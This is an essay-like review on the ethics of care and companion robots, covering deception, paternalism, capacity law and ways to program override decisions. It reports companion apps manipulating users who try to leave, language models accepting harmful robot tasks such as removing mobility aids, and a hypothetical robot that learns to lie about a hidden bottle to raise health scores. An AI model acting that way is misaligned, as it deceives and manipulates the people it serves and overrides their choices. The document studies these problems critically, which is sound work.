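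People object to some kinds of deception by robots more than others. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people to each judge one of three stories. In the first, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot films a visitor without her knowledge. In the third, a robot moving furniture in a shop falsely complains of pain. People disapproved most of the secret filming. They disapproved least of the lie about the husband, although they considered it about as deceptive as the faked pain. Many thought the lie spared the woman unnecessary grief.

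The survey counts somewhat against the fifth premise, since many people accept a deception that protects someone. But it measured reactions to short stories, none of which involved a robot that pretends to love its user. Such pretence is hard to defend if it brings no benefit. The relationship-seeking chatbot that Kirk and colleagues tested claimed to have feelings, and a month of conversations with it did not measurably improve people's emotional health. A maker could keep the jokes and the friendly voice, and have the robot answer truthfully when its user asks whether it loves her.

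### Making it hard to leave

Companies that earn more when people stay longer have a reason to make leaving difficult. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

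In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with shares ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some implied that the user was leaving too early, and others that leaving would hurt the companion. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies and was the only one that sold no extras. One app can't prove that the business model makes the difference, but it shows that a companion app can respond without manipulating users who want to leave. The study does not establish whether the other companies intended the manipulative replies or whether their characters produced them as part of a role.

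De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics keep people in a chat longer. After a 15-minute chat with an AI companion, 1,161 adults sent a goodbye message and got one of six replies. Those who received a plain goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those whose companion hinted that it had one more thing to tell them stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got a needy reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", stayed for 42 seconds.

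Curiosity explained the extra time after the hint, and anger explained some of the additional messages. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely.

These were single conversations with a stranger, and guilt played no detectable part. Guilt might matter more after a year with the same companion. The study did not involve robots, which stay in the room after the user says goodbye and may be able to follow her. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that a physical body can make a machine more persuasive. They cite healthcare research in which people trusted a robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more, but also studies that found no difference in trust.

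### Dependence, lost skills and withdrawal

Andriella and colleagues also mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. One case shows that strong attachment can happen, but not how common it is. The attachment may not be harmful, since many people sleep better with a familiar object, but it leaves the resident vulnerable if the robot breaks or the home takes it away.

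People can come to depend on a robot for everyday tasks as well as for company, and lose the skills they stop practising. Suppose a robot offers to do up a woman's buttons whenever it predicts that she will need more than two minutes. She needs three, so the robot offers every morning and she accepts. After six months without practice she needs five minutes, which is even further over the robot's threshold. She is dressed sooner each day with the robot's help, but takes longer than she used to when it is charging and she has to dress herself.

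Andriella and colleagues warn that engagement and efficiency measures would count a robot as successful for saving its user effort, even if the user loses abilities as a result. Much of their evidence comes from other fields, such as research on automated help in education, so it is uncertain how often robots cause such losses. Makers could find out by testing what users can do unaided before they receive the robot and again every few months. If the user agrees, the robot could also wait a little longer before helping, so that the user gets more practice. Someone with a progressive illness may prefer to save her energy for the garden, and she would be right to refuse the practice.

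Dependence becomes most obvious when the service ends. Moxie was a talking robot for children that cost about $800 and relied on remote servers for its conversations. In December 2024, its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed, and warned that the robots would soon stop working. Parents had to explain to their children that Moxie would no longer talk to them. Embodied later released software that let owners with technical skills run the robot from a home computer.

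Moxie's users were children, but losing a companion robot could hurt an 85-year-old who lives alone at least as much. A trial that ends while the robot still works would measure the benefits of her attachment but not the harm of losing the robot. Andriella and colleagues recommend that makers plan for the end of a robot's service and help users regain their independence. For example, a maker could give several months' notice and make basic functions, such as medicine reminders, work without its servers.

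### Direct physical harm

Some newer robots use language models to decide how to carry out spoken requests. In one common method, the robot has a fixed list of actions, such as "go to the table", and the model estimates how likely each one is to advance the task. This lets people speak to the robot in ordinary language, but the robot may also physically act on the model's errors.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues described harmful tasks to models and asked whether each task was acceptable and feasible for a robot. They also asked about impossible tasks, to see whether the models would recognise them. All the models failed the safety tests. The requests that models accepted included taking away people's mobility aids. For someone who can't walk without a frame, this could mean a fall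 or hours stuck in a chair.

A robot can harm its user by moving her mobility aid out of reach, even when nobody intends harm. A visiting grandson might tell the robot to clear the hallway where her walking frame is. A robot scored on its user's daily steps might also predict a higher score if it moved her wheelchair out of reach. A model that only checks whether a request sounds violent would approve both actions. A fixed rule against moving a mobility aid beyond the user's reach without her agreement would be safer, because it would apply whatever the model concluded.

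The same study found bias against disabled people. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, what expression a robot should show to different people. It chose pity for someone described as blind or mute, and happiness or a neutral face for most others. When choosing whom to ask to cook dinner, it preferred a non-disabled person to a disabled one, whatever the disability. A home robot with this bias might take over the cooking from a blind woman who has cooked all her life.

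The tests used written questions, so no robot took anyone's wheelchair. The models are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may refuse more of these requests. But a refusal rate that is acceptable in a chatbot may be too low in a machine that can move a wheelchair. If a robot received one such request a week and wrongly carried out 1% of them, it would carry one out about every two years.

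### What the law covers

The broadest of the new laws is the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The Act covers AI in physical products, including robots. However, the bans apply only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They would probably cover a robot that talked a man with dementia out of his savings, but probably not one that kept him up for an extra minute with a hint of gossip, although, according to the Act's preamble, harms can accumulate over time.

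California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, focus more on disclosure and suicide. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York requires companions to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human, and it gives children additional protection.

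Both laws define a companion by what it does, and neither limits the definition to apps. A robot like ElliQ, which converses, remembers its user and asks how she is feeling, seems to fit both definitions. California exempts some voice-controlled speakers, but not those that sustain a relationship with the user. Paro does not use language, so it probably falls outside both laws.

Disclosure would do little to correct the false belief that worried the Sparrows. ElliQ's user can see that it is a machine but may still believe that it cares about her. SB 243 also does not directly limit the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. An earlier draft would have required companies to avoid unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed this.

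China has gone further with its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The regulator's December 2025 draft prohibited companies from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. It also required an easy way to leave a conversation, a reminder after two hours of continuous use and notice before a company withdraws a service. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, which seems to include talking companion robots.

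None of these laws deals specifically with a robot that puts someone's walking frame in a cupboard. Such cases fall under general product-safety law and technical standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. ISO 13482 was first published in 2014, several years before engineers began to control robots with large language models.

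## When is a robot's interference paternalistic, and when is it justified?

A robot might put a woman's walking frame in a cupboard to prevent a fall. Even if it estimated her risk correctly, she could still complain that it was being paternalistic, because the decision to walk was hers.

Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, starts from the classic definition of paternalism, which the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave in 1972. Dworkin later divided it into three conditions. One party, A, acts paternalistically towards another, B, when:

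- A interferes with B's liberty or autonomy, by doing something or by failing to do it;
- B has not consented; and
- A does so only because A believes it will be good for B.

### Five things a robot might do

Joan is 82 and has a weak heart, but her mind is clear. She walks with difficulty and cannot reach the shelf where she keeps her whisky. The table applies Dworkin's conditions to five things her robot might do.

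| What the robot does | Interference? | Consent? | Motive of the people behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds her to take her tablets | Hardly any, unless it carries on after she tells it to stop | Yes, if she set the reminder | Her health |
| Nudges her by listing soup before cake | Disputed, since she can still have cake | Probably not, if she doesn't know why soup comes first | Her health |
| Alerts her daughter when she falls | Yes, because Joan no longer controls who knows | Only if she agreed to these alerts | Her safety, and often her daughter's peace of mind |
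| Refuses to fetch her whisky | Yes, because she cannot get it herself | Probably not | Her health, and perhaps the maker's fear of a lawsuit |
| Locks the front door at night | Yes | Only if she asked for it | Her safety |

The locked door is the clearest case of paternalism, but it would not be paternalistic if Joan sometimes sleepwalked and had asked for the door to be locked. The reminder is the mildest case, but if Joan set it last spring and today tells the robot to be quiet, repeating it every ten minutes interferes with her evening without her consent.

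A robot's refusal to fetch Joan's whisky is an omission, but it is closer to moving the bottle out of her reach than to refusing a favour. People may usually refuse each other favours, and a neighbour who won't go to the shop for Joan does not restrict her liberty, because his time is his own. The robot has no plans that the errand would interrupt, and Joan relies on it to reach the shelf.

The alert exposes a weakness in Dworkin's definition, which requires the interference to be *only* for the person's own good. An alert that also eases her daughter's worry is therefore not strictly paternalistic. A maker could avoid the label by citing its insurance costs, but Joan would be no happier about the alert. Calling an action paternalistic identifies one kind of reason for it but doesn't settle whether that reason is good enough.

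### Can a robot without intentions be paternalistic?

Dworkin's definition requires a belief about what is good for someone, and most people doubt that a care robot has such beliefs. Ghosh and colleagues agree that robots cannot form the intentions behind human paternalism, but argue that robots can still carry out paternalistic actions. They call this "robot-mediated paternalism", which happens when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who either doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. On their account, we should judge the robot's behaviour in the context of the human-led design process that produced it.

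Ghosh and colleagues also distinguish a robot's general aim from its methods. Joan might welcome a robot that promotes healthy eating and suggests recipes, but object if it records her meals.

Their answer works well when somebody has written a rule against whisky, but less obviously when the robot has learned the behaviour. Suppose a company trains a robot to raise its users' health scores, and the robot learns to claim it can't find the bottle because doing so improves the scores. Nobody intended that trick, but the company intended to benefit its users and chose to let the software find the means, so it still seems responsible for the paternalism.

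The definition may be too broad in another way, because it doesn't require interference. If Joan's robot helps her daughter plan a surprise birthday party, it takes part in something meant to benefit Joan without her knowing the aim, but few people would call that paternalism. Adding Dworkin's interference condition would exclude the party while still covering the case of the hidden bottle.

Liedo draws on the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho's argument that paternalism is acceptable only within the right kind of relationship. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger may not. A robot cannot have such a relationship with its user, so it may not do some things that a relative may. Liedo concludes that a robot should never override a competent older user on its own, though it may take part in an intervention that people have justified by the usual human standards and are carrying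 out themselves.

One difficulty for Ho is that a stranger may surely pull a man out of the path of a bus he hasn't seen. Another is that if the paternalism comes from the people behind the robot, their relationship with Joan is the one that matters. Joan has a relationship with her daughter but not with the manufacturer, so the argument counts more heavily against overrides that a manufacturer builds in than against those a family agrees on. However, a loving daughter can also have poor judgement.

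### Mill's unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to use power over a competent adult against his will. People may warn him, reason with him or beg him, but they may not compel him for his own good.

Mill thought that a person usually knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might interfere, so interference will often go wrong. He also thought that people develop judgement and character by making choices. A life that others arrange well may therefore be worse than one a person arranges rather badly for himself. With years of data, a robot might one day predict Joan's health better than she can, which would weaken the argument from knowledge but not the argument from character.

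Mill did allow one kind of interference. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill says this does not really infringe his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, people should warn him and let him decide.

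A robot could follow the same rule. If a sensor detects a gas leak while Joan is about to light the stove, the robot may block her way until it has told her, since she doesn't want an explosion. But she knows what her doctor thinks of her nightly whisky and has decided it is worth the risk, so on Mill's view the robot may warn her but must then fetch the glass.

Mill limited his principle to people who can look after themselves. Walter, who has dementia, heads for the door in his slippers at two o'clock one January morning because he thinks he is late for work at an office that closed thirty years ago. Mill would let someone stop him. Mill's arguments still partly apply to Walter's daily life, because Walter knows better than anyone whether he feels cold or is enjoying the music.

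### Soft paternalism

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg developed the idea behind the bridge example into a general theory. Soft paternalists allow interference with a dangerous choice only if the choice is not voluntary enough, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists would also override informed and voluntary choices. Feinberg doubted that soft paternalism was really paternalism, since it protects people from choices that are not truly their own.

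Feinberg held that choices can be more or less voluntary, and that the riskier and less reversible a choice is, the more voluntary it must be before others have to respect it. A robot doesn't need to check how voluntary Joan's choice is before serving her cake for dinner. If she asks for whisky half an hour after taking a strong sleeping pill, the robot should mention the pill before it fetches the bottle, because she may have forgotten it and be glad of the reminder. If she remembers the pill, understands the danger and calmly repeats her request, a soft paternalist has no remaining reason to refuse for her own sake.

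Walter's trip to the office is not voluntary in this sense, because it rests on a false belief that he cannot correct. Telling him that he retired long ago may upset him, and he may forget it within minutes. Someone might have to keep him in until morning. But his mistake justifies stopping only that trip, not keeping him indoors the next afternoon when he wants to sit in the garden.

Soft paternalism is dangerous mainly because hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary. People make decisions when they are tired, in pain or badly informed. If the standard for a voluntary choice is strict enough, a robot could override almost anyone and its maker could still call the paternalism soft. Joan's family could also misuse the idea by questioning her competence only when they dislike her decision.

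### What capacity law requires

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, guards against some of this misuse. It presumes that every adult has decision-making capacity. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate her choice. An unwise decision alone is not proof of this, and others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she lacks capacity.

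Joan's choice to drink whisky is the sort of unwise decision the Act protects. Walter may be unable to decide at 2 a.m. whether to go out, yet able to decide at noon what to have for lunch. The Act requires a fresh judgement about each decision when it arises, so a robot with a single setting for "user has dementia" would conflict with the Act's approach.

If Walter lacks capacity, other people must act in his best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work. They must take account of his past and present wishes. For example, if he never drank alcohol before but now asks for whisky every evening, they must consider both facts, and neither is decisive. Carers may restrain him only if they reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to him and the restraint is proportionate. Keeping him under continuous control may require separate legal authorisation.

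These rules depend on what a person reasonably believes, and a robot's calculation probably could not replace that belief. A carer could assess Walter in advance, but his capacity may have changed by the time he reaches the door. It might be better for the robot to call someone who is awake, show them what is happening and let them decide. This would cost money, but so would most other ways of keeping Walter safe at night.

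The United Nations disability convention, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, appears to demand more. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that a lack of mental capacity is never a reason to deny someone legal capacity. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee would base decisions on the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her "best interests".

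Critics doubt that this can work when a person's wishes conflict. Walter wants to catch his bus, but presumably he also doesn't want to freeze. Supporters can reply that the first response should be to help him, for example by having someone put a coat on him and walk round the block with him. If nobody can come, someone still has to decide which wish to follow, and that decision may look much like a judgement about his best interests. Even then, under the committee's approach, people would have to ask what Walter is trying to do before they asked how to keep him in.

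### Nudges

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a gentler kind of influence, the nudge, which changes how choices appear, and so what people tend to choose, without removing any option or making it much more expensive. They want nudges to make people better off by their own standards. They also point out that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food first, and Joan's robot has to name the lunch options in some order.

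That argument works for the order of a menu, but not for a robot that waits until Joan is tired to bring up bedtime, because the robot could have asked at another time or said nothing. A nudge that serves someone else, such as a supermarket, is not paternalistic and raises different problems.

Many nudges also work best when people don't notice them. Ghosh and colleagues cite the philosopher Kuhler, who argues that such hidden influence can be irresponsible because users may put too much trust in the system behind it. Joan may assume that the robot lists soup first because there is plenty of it. The maker could tell her that the robot puts healthier meals first and let her turn this off. If the nudge stopped working once she knew about it, that would be a good reason not to use it.

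Persistence also matters. A human aide will eventually get tired of suggesting a walk, but a robot can repeat the suggestion all day. At some point Joan will walk just to make it stop. She would still be free to refuse, but refusing would be so tiresome that the suggestion would no longer be a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense.

Nudges are harder to identify when the person has dementia. Suppose the robot dims the hall lights so that Walter is less likely to see the front door. Joan could still find the door, but Walter may have lost the option of leaving. Dimming the lights isn't necessarily wrong, since it may be kinder than locking the door. But whoever chooses to do it should justify it as a restriction and make sure Walter doesn't trip in the dark.

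### The case for coercion

The philosopher Sarah Conly finds nudges too weak and too manipulative. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people are systematically bad at choosing the means to their own ends. A smoker who wants a long, healthy life may keep smoking because the danger seems distant and he expects to be lucky. Stopping him would help him get what he wants, so Conly would ban cigarettes. She accepts a ban only if the activity conflicts with people's own long-term aims, the ban works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it is the most efficient way to prevent the activity.

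Suppose Joan's greatest wish is to attend her granddaughter's wedding next June. If a nightly whisky made this much less likely, Conly's argument would give the robot a reason to refuse. But one drink probably makes only a small difference, and the whisky may itself be one of the pleasures Joan wants to live for. London and Heidari's capability model has a similar implication because it ties the justification for interfering to the person's own life plan. Both approaches protect Joan from people who want to impose their values on her, but not from a robot that misreads her plans, as it easily could if it inferred them from her shopping and conversations.

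Conly is also defending laws, which apply to everyone and which citizens can debate before they pass and campaign against afterwards. A rule in Joan's robot may apply only to her, and she may not find out about it until she asks for a drink.

Her requirement that the benefits outweigh the harms is useful in Walter's case, because his incapacity is a reason to protect him but does not show that a particular restriction helps. Locking the door and leaving him to hammer on it in terror for an hour may do more harm than letting him spend ten minutes outside with a carer.

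Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) depicts an extreme form of protective coercion. Humanoid robots arrive in a town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over the work, prevent anything that could injure anyone, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. By the end, the main character, Underhill, pretends to be happy to avoid the operation, and he has nothing left to do but sit with folded hands.

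Many of the humanoids' restrictions would look reasonable on their own. Taking away the car prevents crashes, and taking away dangerous tools prevents cuts. A robot that weighed the harms and benefits of each restriction separately might approve every one and leave people with nothing worth doing. A designer would have to consider the total effect on a person's life and count the loss of purpose as a harm.

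Hedonists would have trouble objecting to the brain surgery if the patients really were happier. Mill could object that the patients no longer live lives of their own. A soft paternalist could object too, since the patients were competent adults who had refused. Real care robots are far weaker than Williamson's, but the story suggests that, as a safeguard, competent users should always be able to get rid of the robot.

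### Is paternalism insulting?

Some philosophers think paternalism would be objectionable even if it always worked. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalists substitute their own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's to decide, because they consider their own superior. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), similarly holds that paternalism involves a negative judgement about someone's ability to run their own life, and so treats an adult like a child. On this view, even a gift can be paternalistic. If Joan's daughter gives her a year of healthy ready meals because she thinks Joan can't be trusted with money, Joan has more food and no less liberty, but she may reasonably feel insulted.

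This explains why similar reminders can feel different. Joan takes no offence when the robot reminds her about a dental appointment she entered herself. But she may be furious when it asks whether she has remembered to wash, because somebody evidently thought a woman of her age might forget.

Conly replies that recognising a common human weakness insults nobody, because everyone forgets things and underestimates risks, including the people who write the rules. This argument works well for a feature that treats all users the same way, but poorly for an "older adult mode" that refuses to fetch alcohol for anyone over 75, because that mode singles people out by age without any evidence about them.

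The objection has less force in Walter's case, because the negative judgement of his decision to go to work is correct. Quong also holds that paternalism is only presumptively wrong, so a strong enough reason can outweigh the insult. But people in the early stages of dementia often know that others doubt them, and a restriction can humiliate someone who needs it. A robot that tells Walter the buses have not started yet may spare his pride, though only if this is true. Telling him he isn't allowed out will probably make him angrier.

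A robot's interference can insult its user even though the robot has no opinion of them. The insult that Shiffrin and Quong describe comes from the judgement behind an action, and the people who set up the robot can make that judgement about a user they have never met. The robot's lack of opinion could still make some help easier to accept, and a man may prefer a machine to his son when he needs help in the bathroom.

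### Prejudice about disability and age

Disabled people have particular reason to distrust such judgements. Ghosh and colleagues define "ableist paternalism" as well-meant interference based on the mistaken assumption that disabled people need help or supervision simply because they are disabled. It includes giving unwanted help, treating adults like children, and dismissing people's decisions by claiming they don't know what they want.

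The assumption can enter during a robot's design. Ghosh and colleagues use the term "disability dongle", coined by the disability advocate Liz Jackson, for an impressive device that fails to meet disabled people's actual needs. Their example is a stair-climbing wheelchair, which they consider impractical and which leaves buildings as inaccessible as before. Designers who regard disability as a defect in the person will tend to build robots that correct the person, while those who also consider the building may decide that a ramp would be better.

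A wheelchair user might fairly answer that she wants a device that lets her visit her friend's flat now, because the landlord has been promising a ramp for years. She can want the device without accepting that there is something wrong with her. The critique is strongest when designers have not asked disabled people whether they would prefer a device or a more accessible building.

Another reply is that impairments can bring real dangers. María, whose son offered her a robot that would send him alerts, faces a higher risk of another stroke. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person's decision, and give dementia as an example. One way to separate reasonable concern from prejudice is to compare the risk with those that other adults are left free to take. A 50-year-old who rides a motorcycle may face more danger than Joan does when she crosses her kitchen,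 but nobody proposes sending his daughter alerts about his riding.

Liedo describes a similar problem with age, which she calls "masked ageism". It comes from good intentions, for example when designers assume that all older people want help with cooking. Too much help can teach people that they are helpless, which seems to confirm the assumption. Liedo recommends that users and people close to them decide the robot's tasks together. This would help Joan only if her family listened to her; otherwise, the robot's tasks would reflect her family's prejudice instead of the designers'.

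### Relational autonomy

Defenders of relational autonomy think Joan's autonomy requires more than freedom from interference, because people rely on others both to learn how to make decisions and to keep making them. A woman whose family treats her as incapable may lose the confidence to decide anything, even if nobody stops her. Liedo therefore wants assistive robots to support the conditions for autonomy, such as self-knowledge, self-esteem and contact with people the user trusts. A robot could do this by explaining Joan's blood-pressure readings in plain language and letting her choose who else sees them.

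In *Relational autonomy with robots*, Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) apply this approach to a pilot of meal-assistance robots in a palliative care hospital. They look at how the robot fits into the patient's wider network of care, and reject the habit of studying only the patient and the robot. A patient who feeds himself with a robot arm still depends on somebody to cut up the food and set up the arm.

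Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, argues that the relational view is especially helpful in early dementia. Relatives and friends can help work out what a person wants by drawing on the values that person has lived by, and they must be able to justify their decisions. Kropf thinks robots can contribute by finding out a person's preferences and acting on them or passing them on. He also sees their patience as an advantage, since a robot can answer the same question a hundred times.

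Kropf considers a robot that intervenes to stop someone falling out of a chair. He compares it with a nurse, whom people would accuse of neglect if she did nothing, and says that such an intervention even strengthens the person's relational autonomy. The comparison is a good argument that the intervention can be right, but much weaker evidence that it increases autonomy. If someone understands the risk and wants to lean out of his chair to reach the cat, catching him protects his hip but overrides his choice, and saying that this strengthens his autonomy hides the conflict between his safety and his choice.

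The main risk of relational accounts is that once other people help to constitute Walter's autonomy, they can more easily present their own wishes as his. Liedo avoids most of this problem because she does not let a robot override competent users, whatever their families think. For people who are no longer competent, it would help to record whether each decision follows what they want now, what they used to want, or what somebody else thinks is best. Relatives could then see which of these they disagree about.

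### Putting autonomy above safety

*Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) proposes a framework for robots whose users are frail but have mental capacity. It was written for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted Care-O-bot as a home companion. Care-O-bot is a mobile robot that can fetch things, give reminders and detect falls. The framework contains six values: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, autonomy should normally take priority.

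Sorell and Draper distinguish autonomy from independence. A man can freely choose to be a sailor and still depend on a shipping company to hire him. Similarly, Joan, who can't reach her whisky, makes her own decisions but depends on the robot to carry them out. Her need for help is no reason to take those decisions away from her.

Sorell and Draper's main argument is that people should treat older adults as they treat younger ones unless there is a relevant difference. Many 40-year-olds are forgetful or have trouble walking, and they keep the right to make their own mistakes. If Joan would rather be bruised for a week than use her walking frame, the robot should let her get up without it. Sorell and Draper suggest that she should be able to switch off its prompts about the frame, and perhaps turn them on again later.

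Sorell and Draper still put safety first in extreme cases. In an example from the roboticists Noel and Amanda Sharkey, a user orders a lifting robot to drop her over a high balcony. Sorell and Draper would program the robot to refuse, even if her wish to die were competent, because the robot could not normally determine that it was competent. This is essentially soft paternalism, with a strict standard because death is irreversible. They also think a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes, although they don't say exactly when.

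Their treatment of floods is a good model for less dramatic cases. If a bath overflows, the robot may turn off the water at once, but it should then ask Joan, not an outsider, what to do next. This limits the damage without taking the decision away from her.

Sorell and Draper are less certain about rehabilitation, where a patient may need pushing and a physiotherapist sometimes coaxes or even bullies the patient into repeating painful movements. They suggest that a robot might refuse to do things its user could do for herself, depending on what she agreed to when it arrived. But it is unclear how much pressure such an agreement would permit. If Joan's robot refused every other task until she took her medicine, it would be withholding help that has nothing to do with the danger, unlike a robot that refused to fetch whisky. She might go without water because she refused a tablet. Even if she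 had agreed to this on a good day, she should still be able to change her mind, and the robot should never withhold food, water or help with the toilet to make her comply.

The framework does not cover people without capacity, so it offers little guidance on Walter. It may also be unfair to carers, who have to deal with the results when Joan takes risks. Sorell and Draper reply that the robot is for people with only moderate disabilities, and that carers who want to restrict these users bear the burden of proof.

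### What older people and carers thought

ACCOMPANY then tested the framework on people who might have to live with such a robot. Researchers held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, with 123 participants who were either older people, family carers or professional carers. The groups discussed four fictional users:

- Marie has leg ulcers and ignores the robot when it encourages her to walk.
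- Frank enjoys talking about fishing with one old friend, and his daughter wants the robot to steer him to an online forum.
- Nina is rude to people, so her robot refuses to help until she says please.
- Louis falls about once a week and plays online poker through the robot. His daughters-in-law want it to alert them to every fall and block the gambling.

Participants generally agreed that autonomy comes first, except sometimes when there is a risk of serious harm. They preferred compromise to a strict ranking. One participant suggested that Frank could try the forum and drop it if he disliked it, and another suggested that Marie should help set the times of her walks. Professional carers were less inclined than the others to settle a dispute in the older person's favour, partly because they had other clients to look after.

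Many participants accepted pressure from a human carer that they would not accept from a robot. They thought a person could explain, listen and judge when to give up, whereas a robot might wear someone down. They also worried that a user who relied on the robot could come to harm if it refused to help. For example, Marie might become dehydrated if the robot would not bring her a drink and she would not fetch one herself. Some were alarmed that Nina's robot withheld help because of her manners.

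Prior agreement was a popular solution. Several participants argued that someone who had chosen to have the robot should accept what it did, and many thought that whoever paid for it could reasonably take it away if the user kept ignoring it. This is fair if the user had a real choice, but if the alternative was a care home, her agreement shows little about whether she accepts each of the robot's functions.

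These discussions give the framework limited support. The users were fictional, and the researchers did not count how many people held each view. The people who proposed the six values also helped analyse the transcripts and looked for those values in them, which may have made other values harder to spot.

Participants disagreed most strongly with Louis about falls. He wanted no alerts, because he could usually get up with the robot's help. But he had recently lain on the floor for several hours, developed a bladder infection and spent days in bed. In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help even if he objected. Most participants would let him choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited. One professional carer suggested that it call after he had been in the same spot for ten minutes.

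A robot could first ask Louis whether he wants help. If he doesn't answer, it should call someone, since his general dislike of alerts is weak evidence that he would refuse help while unconscious. Calling would then be soft paternalism at most. If he answers clearly after ten minutes that he is all right and wants to be left alone, most participants would apparently still have the robot call. Calling would then be hard paternalism, unless the robot does it for his daughters-in-law's sake, to spare them another week of nursing him.

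## How can a robot be programmed to choose between obeying and overriding?

If a robot calls for help after Louis has clearly told it not to, somebody wrote or trained the software that made it do so. The most direct way to program this choice is to have the robot compare the expected value of obeying with that of overriding.

Suppose Joan takes a daily tablet for her weak heart. One evening she tells her robot that she is skipping the tablet and that it must not tell the nurse. The robot can obey, or it can override her by messaging the nurse. If obeying is worth 0, then:

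value of overriding = p × B − (1 − p) × L − A

Here p is the chance that the message helps, B is the benefit if it does, and L is the loss if it does not. For example, Joan might have had a good reason to skip the tablet and might now hide her tablets from the robot. A is the harm to her autonomy.

Suppose p = 0.8, B = 10 and L = 15. Overriding is then worth 8 − 3 − A, or 5 − A. If A is 4, the result is 1 and the robot messages the nurse. If A is 6, the result is −1 and it obeys. The robot has the same evidence about Joan's heart in both cases, but the designer has put a different value on her autonomy. Overriding is worthwhile only if p is above 0.76 when A is 4, or above 0.84 when A is 6, and a robot with a camera and a wristband can rarely estimate p that precisely.

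The robot could instead explain what the tablet does and ask again whether it may tell the nurse. If Joan answers truthfully and is well informed, she will agree in the 80% of cases where the message would help and refuse in the rest. Asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − c, or 8 − c, where c is the harm done by asking, such as annoying her. Asking doesn't reduce her autonomy, because the nurse hears about the tablet only if Joan agrees. With A at 4, asking is better than overriding if c is less than 7.

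This advantage depends on her answer. Suppose she gives the right answer with probability r, whether or not the message would help. Then:

value of asking = r × p × B − (1 − r) × (1 − p) × L − c

The table uses the same numbers, with c = 2.

| Chance that her answer is right | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 90% | 4.9 |
| 70% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 |

At 50%, her answer is no better than a coin toss, and asking is worth 0.5, which is less than overriding if A is 4. Even 0.5 is too high, because a random "yes" is not consent. If the robot also subtracts 4 for autonomy whenever she says yes, asking is worth −1.5.

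It also matters which answer a person gives out of habit. If she says no, she loses the benefit of the message but is otherwise no worse off than if the robot had obeyed. If she says yes to everything, the robot in effect overrides her every time, and its records will show that she consented.

### Rules learned from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a robot that faced almost the same choice as Joan's. They gave it three prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. These are to prevent harm, to benefit the patient and to respect her autonomy.

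*Robot Be Good*, in Scientific American, describes a program that decides when a robot should remind a patient to take medicine and when it should email an overseer, typically a doctor. The overseer enters the time for the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit of taking it and how long the patient can wait before losing that benefit. As time passes, the robot recalculates how well each action would fulfil each duty. It reminds the patient when its rule favours a reminder, and emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons put this program into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring her the medicine and talk to her.

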